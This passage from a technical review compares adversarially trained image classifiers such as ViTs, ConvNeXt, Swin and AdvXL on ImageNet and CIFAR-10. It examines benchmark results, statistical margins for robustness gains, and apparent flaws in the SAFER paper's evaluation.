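Singh and colleagues took networks they had trained at a budget of 4/255 and fine-tuned them for 25 epochs at 8/255. ConvNeXt-B with the new stem reached 33.2%, compared with 28.7% for an XCiT-L12 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained at 8/255 from the start.

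Before fine-tuning, the ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255 already had 30.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than XCiT-L12. Fine-tuning added 2.8 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, so it is worthwhile only if the application needs the larger perturbation budget.

The weights trained at 8/255 are also useful on smaller datasets. An XCiT-S12 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 39.49% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while fine-tuning the robust ImageNet version gave 56.14%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, also fine-tuned from robust ImageNet weights, reached 58.17%. Both fine-tuned models scored higher than Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, which started from ordinary ImageNet weights and reached 50.03%, though the networks also differ in other ways.

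A larger input gives the attacker more values to change, but it can still raise robust accuracy. When Singh and colleagues tested the ConvNeXt-B trained at 224×224 on 256×256 images, its accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The network classifies larger images better, and at this budget that outweighs the effect of giving the attacker 31% more values. At 8/255 and 320×320, the extra values matter more, and accuracy falls from 30.4% to 27.9%. A gain of about one point in a new paper could therefore come from the test resolution alone.

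### Training on a billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, moved adversarial training from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks:

1. Shrink the images, to 84×84 pixels for the largest models, and attack them with one or two PGD steps. With 14×14 patches, this leaves 36 patches per image instead of 256.
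2. Train the image network to match each attacked image with its caption. A text encoder from CLIP-style training, which stays fixed, turns the captions into vectors.
3. Fine-tune on images of 224×224 pixels with three attack steps. The largest models get a further short stage at 336×336.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the loss compares every image in a batch with every caption. If hᵢ is the vector for image i, tⱼ the vector for caption j and τ a trained scale, the loss for image i is

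−log [exp(hᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(hᵢ·tⱼ / τ)]

and the full loss averages this with the same expression for matching captions to images. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss.

In tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, training first on 112×112 images cut the computation of the main stage by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by two points. Accuracy was 52.5% whether training started with one attack step or three. Without fine-tuning on full-size images, it was only 39.3%.

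Wang and colleagues then increased the data, the length of training and the size of the network. ViT-L/16's accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 54.7% to 56.1% when they added ImageNet-21k but kept the number of training samples fixed, so more varied images help even without longer training. Tripling the samples in the main stage raised accuracy to 58.3%, and using a web dataset of 400 million images with still longer training raised it to 62.2%. The larger ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points better than ViT-L with ImageNet alone but 2.2 points better with ImageNet-21k.

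The largest model, ViT-g/14, has a billion parameters and reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier AutoAttack result in the paper's comparison was 59.6%, for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. ViT-g used about 12 times as much computation and far more data, so the 11.4-point lead is weak evidence about the architecture.

Wang and colleagues compared architectures at two data scales. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20 and ViT-B/16 reached 52.5%. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5%. ViTs may gain more from extra data, as they do in standard training. But the team chose the training settings using a ViT, and training on shrunken images may also suit ViTs better. Swin was left out because a 112×112 image gives it a 3×3 grid in the last stage, smaller than its 7×7 attention window.

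### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the models on RobustBench, lists a Swin-L as the top ImageNet entry at 4/255, with 62.12% robust accuracy. The model uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method applied after training that makes a network's features sparser around their mean. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries use no extra training data. AdvXL's higher results are evidently not on the leaderboard.

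AdvXL still appears to hold the record. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used AdvXL's two largest models as robust image encoders for systems that answer questions about pictures. After their features were mapped linearly into CLIP's feature space, these models kept much more of their accuracy under PGD on new classification tasks than a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-L adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

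The table collects the main results under AutoAttack. "Stem" marks a convolutional stem, and sizes are in millions of parameters.

| Model | Size | Data | Epochs | Budget | Clean | Robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22 | ImageNet | 110 | 4/255 | 66.8 | 37.9 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | ImageNet | 110 | 4/255 | 72.3 | 41.8 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
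| ViT-S, stem | 23 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 72.6 | 48.1 | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T, stem | 29 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 72.7 | 50.2 | Singh and colleagues |
| Swin-B | 88 | ImageNet | 10 | 4/255 | 74.4 | 38.6 | Mo and colleagues |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | ImageNet | 110 | 4/255 | 73.8 | 47.6 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| ViT-B | 87 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 76.6 | 53.5 | Rebuffi and colleagues |
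| ViT-B, stem | 87 | ImageNet | 250 | 4/255 | 76.3 | 54.7 | Singh and colleagues |
| Swin-B | 88 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 76.2 | 56.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B, stem | 89 | ImageNet | 250 | 4/255 | 75.2 | 56.3 | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 78.0 | 58.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 197 | ImageNet | 300 | 4/255 | 78.9 | 59.6 | Liu and colleagues |
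| Swin-L, MeanSparse | – | ImageNet | – | 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | Bunzel |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | DataComp-1B, then ImageNet | – | 4/255 | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | ImageNet | 110 | 8/255 | 63.5 | 25.0 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| ViT-S, stem | 23 | ImageNet | 300 + 25 | 8/255 | 67.5 | 28.2 | Singh and colleagues |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | ImageNet | 110 | 8/255 | 69.2 | 28.7 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
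| ConvNeXt-B, stem | 89 | ImageNet | 250 + 25 | 8/255 | 71.7 | 33.2 | Singh and colleagues |

Robust models still have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel found that RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than networks of the same architecture with standard training, and that none reached the 82.6% median of the undefended models on a public leaderboard. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 exceeds that median at 83.9%, though it needed a billion parameters and more than a billion images.

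## Comparing robustness gains reported in different papers

A reported robustness gain of 5 points is the difference between two accuracies, and researchers often measure only one of them themselves. The gain then also includes the effect of any other differences between the two experiments, such as a slightly smaller perturbation budget or many more training images. The checks in this section are in this order because a mismatch found in an early check can make the later ones pointless.

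1. Align the measurements. Both figures need the same dataset, norm, ε in pixels, attack, input resolution and test images. If the papers used different versions of PGD but both ran AutoAttack, compare the AutoAttack figures.
2. Match the training: model size and patch size, initial weights, extra or generated images, and epochs. A baseline that the same group trained, changing only the new method, is worth far more than one from another paper.
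3. Read clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can rise simply because a model classifies more unmodified images correctly, and it can also rise at the expense of clean accuracy.
4. Compare the remaining difference with sampling error and, if the claim is about a training method, with the variation between training runs.

Jain and Dutta's attention-scaling method shows why clean accuracy matters when comparing robustness gains. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.47 points when added to ordinary PGD training and by 3.31 points when added to TRADES. But clean accuracy fell by 0.82 points with PGD training and rose by 1.15 points with TRADES, so the TRADES result is better despite its slightly smaller robustness gain.

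### Three baselines for the same model

Three groups have each adversarially trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. The models below leave out any new method the group proposed.

| | Shao and colleagues | Jain and Dutta | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 47.6 | 53.14 | 71.31 |
| Clean | 85.9 | 86.14 | 94.35 |
| Share of correct images that the attack breaks | 45% | 38% | 24% |
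| Model name | ViT-B/4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/2 |
| Initial weights | Pre-trained | Pre-trained on ImageNet | No pre-training mentioned |
| Generated images | None | From a diffusion model | 50 million, from a newer diffusion model |
| Loss | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 10 steps | TRADES, 10 steps |
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | Lion |
| Epochs | 20 | 110 | 2,000 |

The highest and lowest baselines are 23.7 points apart, which is 7 to 18 times the gain from Jain and Dutta's method. That method added 1.3 to 3.5 points to the six baselines they tried, a typical range for new methods. Adding 5 points to Shao and colleagues' model would bring it to 52.6%, still less than Jain and Dutta got from plain PGD training.

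The measurement methods match, except possibly in input resolution. A ViT-B/16 needs either smaller patches or larger images on CIFAR-10, and Jain and Dutta don't say in their main text which they used. If they attacked enlarged images, 53.14% is lower than the usual evaluation would give.

Nearly everything about the training differs, so no one can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the 23.7 points. The loss function probably explains little, because switching from PGD to TRADES added 1.6 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and 0.9 in Jain and Dutta's. The generated images probably explain the most, since Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 scored about 17 points lower under PGD attack when trained without them.

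A gain over a weak baseline may also shrink on a stronger one. Jain and Dutta's two weakest baselines, at 53.14% and 54.03%, gained more than 3 points from attention scaling. The other four gained 1.3 to 1.8 points, and the strongest, an XCiT-S12 at 56.14%, gained the least. Nobody has tried the method on a model that already reaches 71%.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points if the papers report only overall accuracy. The 5.5-point difference between the two lower baselines and a gain of 3.5 points are both well outside this margin, but a gain of 1.3 points is within it. On 1,000 images the margin is ±4.4 points, so even a 3.5-point gain would be inconclusive.

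If one model is right and the other wrong on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, an image-by-image comparison narrows the margin of error to ±0.6 points, so a lead of 1.3 points is clear. Researchers could let others do this calculation by publishing a list of the images their model got right.

Sampling error is enough for someone choosing between two checkpoints to deploy. A claim about a training method needs more, because training the same network again with a different random seed gives a different accuracy. If single runs have a standard deviation of s points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of √2 · s. With s = 0.5, the 95% margin from this source alone is

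1.96 × √2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 points

A gain of 1.3 points from one run of each method would then be unconvincing, however many images the researchers tested. Running each method five times would cut the margin to 0.6 points. A gain of 3.5 points is safer, since s would have to be about 1.3 for a gain that large to arise by chance.

However, s is rarely known. Mo and colleagues state in their checklist that they did not report error bars. In Wu and colleagues' tests of label smoothing, four ViT-B/2 models with smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4 scored between 70.88% and 71.07% under AutoAttack, a rough hint that long runs with averaged weights may vary very little. Short runs are probably less stable, especially with settings that sometimes cause training to collapse.

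### Absolute gain, relative gain and reduction in error

Authors can describe the same improvement with three different percentages. Jain and Dutta raised PGD training from 53.14% to 56.61%, which gives

absolute gain: 56.61 − 53.14 = 3.47 points

relative gain: 3.47 / 53.14 = 6.5%

reduction in error: 3.47 / (100 − 53.14) = 7.4%

The same 3.47 points added to Wu and colleagues' 71.31% would be a relative gain of only 4.9% but a 12.1% reduction in error. A given gain in points therefore looks larger as a relative gain when the baseline is low, and larger as a reduction in error when the baseline is high. Absolute gain in points is the safest to compare, as long as the baseline is reported with it. When an abstract gives a gain as "20%", the reader has to check the tables to see which kind it is.

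### SAFER's method and its measure of sharpness

In *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune only the few layers of a vision transformer that they consider most prone to overfitting. The main paper, presented at ICCV, reports typical improvements of around 5% and some as high as 20%. Its tables show that these figures are percentage points.

The method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) but measures sharpness for each layer separately. For layer i with weights wᵢ, a batch B of training images and the adversarial loss L_adv, sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change e to that layer alone can cause:

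γᵢ = Σ_{x in B} [ max_{‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ} L_adv(wᵢ + e, x) − L_adv(wᵢ, x) ]

For a small e, the loss changes by about e · g, where g is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. This product is largest when e points along g, and it then equals ρ‖g‖₂. So, up to a constant factor,

γᵢ ∝ Σ_{x in B} ‖∂L_adv/∂wᵢ‖₂

After a period of ordinary adversarial training, Gopal and colleagues train only the sharpest 5% of layers with SAM and freeze the rest. One backward pass gives the sharpness of every layer, and they reselect the layers every ten epochs. In DeiT-Ti and ViT-S, 5% is two of 36 layers.

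The simplified measure is the length of the gradient. "Sharpness" isn't quite the right word for it, because it contains no information about curvature. It also tends to be larger for larger layers. In a ViT, each MLP matrix has four times as many weights as the matrix that combines the attention heads, so if their gradients were equally large per weight, the MLP matrix's score would be twice as high.

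The measure still seems useful for choosing layers. When Gopal and colleagues fine-tuned randomly chosen layers instead, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower by 4.7 points for DeiT-Ti, 3.9 for ViT-S and 7.6 for Swin-B. This is the best evidence for SAFER, because only the choice of layers changed.

### Which of SAFER's gains hold up

The table gives each model's CIFAR-10 results under three training methods: adversarial training with SGD, adversarial training with SAM on all layers, and SAFER.

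| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 75.46 / 77.12 / 82.36 | 48.10 / 54.45 / 68.50 | 43.62 / 45.12 / 50.12 |
| DeiT-S | 81.43 / 82.10 / 86.01 | 51.88 / 53.64 / 70.26 | 47.10 / 46.55 / 51.58 |
| ViT-S | 79.59 / 80.11 / 83.40 | 50.86 / 52.10 / 68.89 | 46.37 / 48.11 / 50.12 |
| ViT-B | 83.16 / 84.45 / 86.12 | 52.98 / 53.63 / 71.95 | 49.06 / 51.84 / 53.51 |
| Swin-Ti | 79.34 / – / 84.15 | 47.95 / – / 50.99 | 45.98 / – / 49.01 |
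| Swin-S | 79.34 / 82.95 / 86.52 | 48.53 / 51.60 / 52.00 | 44.88 / 47.25 / 50.10 |
| Swin-B | 83.36 / – / 86.78 | 50.19 / – / 53.65 | 46.89 / – / 52.00 |

In the table, only DeiT and ViT gain 18 to 20 points, and only under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, SAFER beats the SGD baseline by 3.0 to 6.5 points and the SAM baseline by 1.7 to 5.0. With SAFER, DeiT and ViT lose more than 18 points of accuracy from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, while Swin loses about 2. Layer selection can't be the main source of the high PGD figures, because DeiT-Ti reached 65.46% under PGD-20 with randomly chosen layers.

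SAFER also beat the SGD baseline by 17 to 19 points under AutoAttack on three sizes of ConViT, but the table omits these results. Those baselines had trained badly and scored only about 30% to 34%. Combining Mo and colleagues' two methods already gave most of this gain, and SAFER beat that combination by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The SGD baselines come from a different experiment. For the ten transformers that both groups list, 28 of the 30 CIFAR-10 figures in the SGD rows match Mo and colleagues' results to the second decimal. So do 29 of the 30 figures for Mo and colleagues' own two methods. The remaining figure, in the PGD-20 column, is Mo and colleagues' accuracy under the CW loss. Retraining would not reproduce so many figures exactly, so Gopal and colleagues evidently copied them.

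Mo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with CutMix and Mixup and attacked at ε = 8/255. Gopal and colleagues trained for 50 epochs before fine-tuning, used only crops and flips, and attacked at ε = 0.03, or 7.65/255. The smaller attack budget alone gives SAFER a small advantage. DeiT-Ti's SGD baseline falls from 75.46% clean accuracy to 43.62% at 8/255, an average of 4.0 points per grey level (1/255), so the difference of 0.35 grey levels accounts for about 1.4 points. The same estimate for ViT-B is 1.5 points, a third of ViT-B's 4.45-point gain.

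The Imagenette results have a similar problem. Mo and colleagues' figures are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test images, but SAFER's figures, such as 67.88% for DeiT-Ti under AutoAttack, are not. SAFER's must come from a different number of images or from an average, though Gopal and colleagues say they report the lowest result rather than an average.

The SAM baselines are more useful, since Gopal and colleagues apparently trained them themselves and attacked them at the same ε. They also tested all three versions of the larger ViT-L, which Mo and colleagues did not test. Under PGD-20, ViT-L scored 55.41% with SGD, 68.58% with SAM and 70.42% with SAFER. SAFER therefore improved on SGD by 15 points but on SAM by less than two.

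Gopal and colleagues repeated every experiment at least ten times and reported the lowest accuracy. The effect of this rule depends on whether they repeated the training or only the attack. If they trained ten networks, the lowest of ten normally distributed results lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.3 points for SAFER and 1.0 for the SAM baseline, the rule would lower SAFER by about 0.5 points and the baseline by about 1.5, adding a point to the apparent gain. A single collapsed baseline run would add far more. If they repeated only the attack, the right summary would count an image as a failure when any of the ten attacks broke it. The lowest of the ten average accuracies can miss many of those failures.

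Reporting the worst of ten runs probably puts SAFER at a disadvantage against the baselines copied from Mo and colleagues, whose figures are unlikely to be the worst of ten. Publishing the mean and standard deviation of the ten runs would have settled the question and given readers the run-to-run variation they need.

### Does SAFER pass its own test for gradient masking?

Gopal and colleagues tested for gradient masking by making adversarial images on one network and testing them on another. An attack that can't use the target's gradients should be weaker than one that can. They report that accuracy was higher under these transferred attacks and conclude that SAFER doesn't mask gradients.

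Their own figures for ViT-S contradict this, since attacks transferred from three other models lowered its accuracy more than the direct attack did. Direct PGD-20 left 68.89% accuracy, while PGD-20 images made on DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and Swin-B left 68.40%, 64.23% and 68.50%.

The difference is much larger across attacks. AutoAttack images made on DeiT-Ti left DeiT-S with 54.45% accuracy, while PGD-20 run directly on DeiT-S left 70.26%. Gopal and colleagues compared each attack only with its own transferred version. AutoAttack passes that comparison because running it directly on DeiT-S lowered accuracy further, to 51.58%. But PGD-20, even with full access to DeiT-S, failed on images that the transferred AutoAttack examples broke, and these make up at least 15.8% of the test set. The high PGD figures therefore don't measure robustness, whether the cause is masking or a fault in the code.

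In the supplement, Gopal and colleagues also ran PGD for 100 steps, which lowered DeiT-Ti's accuracy only from 68.50% to 68.04%. They took this as a sign that the attack had converged. But AutoAttack lowered the same model's accuracy to 50.12%, so PGD had converged on a much weaker attack than was possible.

Other results in the supplement are hard to reconcile with one another:

- DeiT-Ti with SAFER kept 50.19% under PGD-20 at ε = 0.07, about the same as under AutoAttack at 0.03.
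- It kept only 28.15% under FAB, which is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. At the same budget, AutoAttack could not leave more than that. The supplement gives no budget for FAB, so a larger one may be the explanation.
- It kept 69.12% under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.03. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows a change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66, about 55 times as much, yet PGD-20 with that budget left almost the same accuracy. The stated ℓ2 budget is probably wrong.

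Some of the main paper's AutoAttack figures are doubtful too. Gopal and colleagues report 38.65% accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.02% under AutoAttack for a ConViT-S trained with SAM, though AutoAttack should be the stronger test.

The evidence supports a gain of roughly 2 to 5 points under AutoAttack for SAFER over SAM applied to all layers. ViT-B's gain of 1.7 points is barely outside the sampling margin and could disappear with variation between runs. The two DeiT models' gains of 5 points are more convincing. Running AutoAttack on the SAM and SAFER checkpoints with all 10,000 images at the usual budget of 8/255 would show how much of the gain is real at that budget.

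### What RobustBench does and doesn't control

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids most of the measurement problems in the SAFER comparison. Each of its main tracks fixes the dataset, norm, ε and attack, so two entries on the same track are comparable as classifiers. According to Bunzel, it also records each model's clean accuracy, architecture, publication venue and year, and whether the model used extra training data.

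Models tested with the same attack may have been trained very differently. Wu and colleagues list four WideResNet-70-16 results from different groups, which range from 63.74% to 70.69% under AutoAttack. The lowest-scoring model was trained on a million generated images for 400 epochs. Another, trained on 100 million images for 2,000 epochs, reached 66.11%. The best was trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million images from a better diffusion model. Labeling models only by whether they used extra data doesn't distinguish these cases, and the number of images doesn't predict the ranking.

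The leaderboard doesn't control for model size, initial weights or computation. It includes only one checkpoint per entry, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. A higher position therefore shows that a model is more robust under AutoAttack, but not that its architecture or training method is better.

Small differences between top-ranked models need the same caution as those reported in papers. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, the post-training method also used on ImageNet's top Swin-L. Its score is 0.31 points above that of Wu and colleagues' best ViT, which is well within sampling error, so neither architecture has a demonstrable lead.

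### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

RobustBench lists a robust model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved without adversarial training. In VanillaBench, from July 2026, Bunzel supplies this missing comparison for 186 models. For a robust model with clean accuracy a and an undefended reference with accuracy r, the gap is simply

Δ_clean = a − r

The choice of reference matters a great deal. The table gives the average gap in points.

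| Track | Models | Best undefended model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best undefended model is the accuracy lost by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available. It reflects differences in architecture and data as well as the effect of adversarial training. The last column comes closest to isolating that effect, but it covers only 90 of the 186 models, and some of those are only loosely matched to their reference networks. Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, although some of those models have convolutional stems that the reference networks lack.

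For the other models, Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture, and some of the substitutes are poor. He assigns WideResNet-70-16 the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%, although WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% in the same study. This probably makes the loss of accuracy from the defense look too small. One robust ℓ2 model appears to beat its undefended counterpart by 0.17 points only because of this substitution.

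Bunzel's CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain an error. The most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its reference. The reference must then be 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with WideResNet-28-10's 80.75% on CIFAR-100, the gap would be 5.6 points. The 14.0-point average for exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than the 17.5-point average.

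Mahmood and colleagues' undefended ViT-B/16 classified 98.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The three robust ViT-B baselines have clean accuracies 13.0, 12.8 and 4.6 points lower, though the undefended model had more pre-training and larger inputs.

Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of images that an attacker alters, C₀ the undefended model's clean accuracy, and C and R the robust model's clean and robust accuracy. If the undefended model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes cost the same, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

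q > (C₀ − C) / (C₀ − C + R)

This threshold is 21% for Shao and colleagues' model and 19% for Jain and Dutta's. It is only 6% for Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, because that model loses less clean accuracy and resists more attacks.
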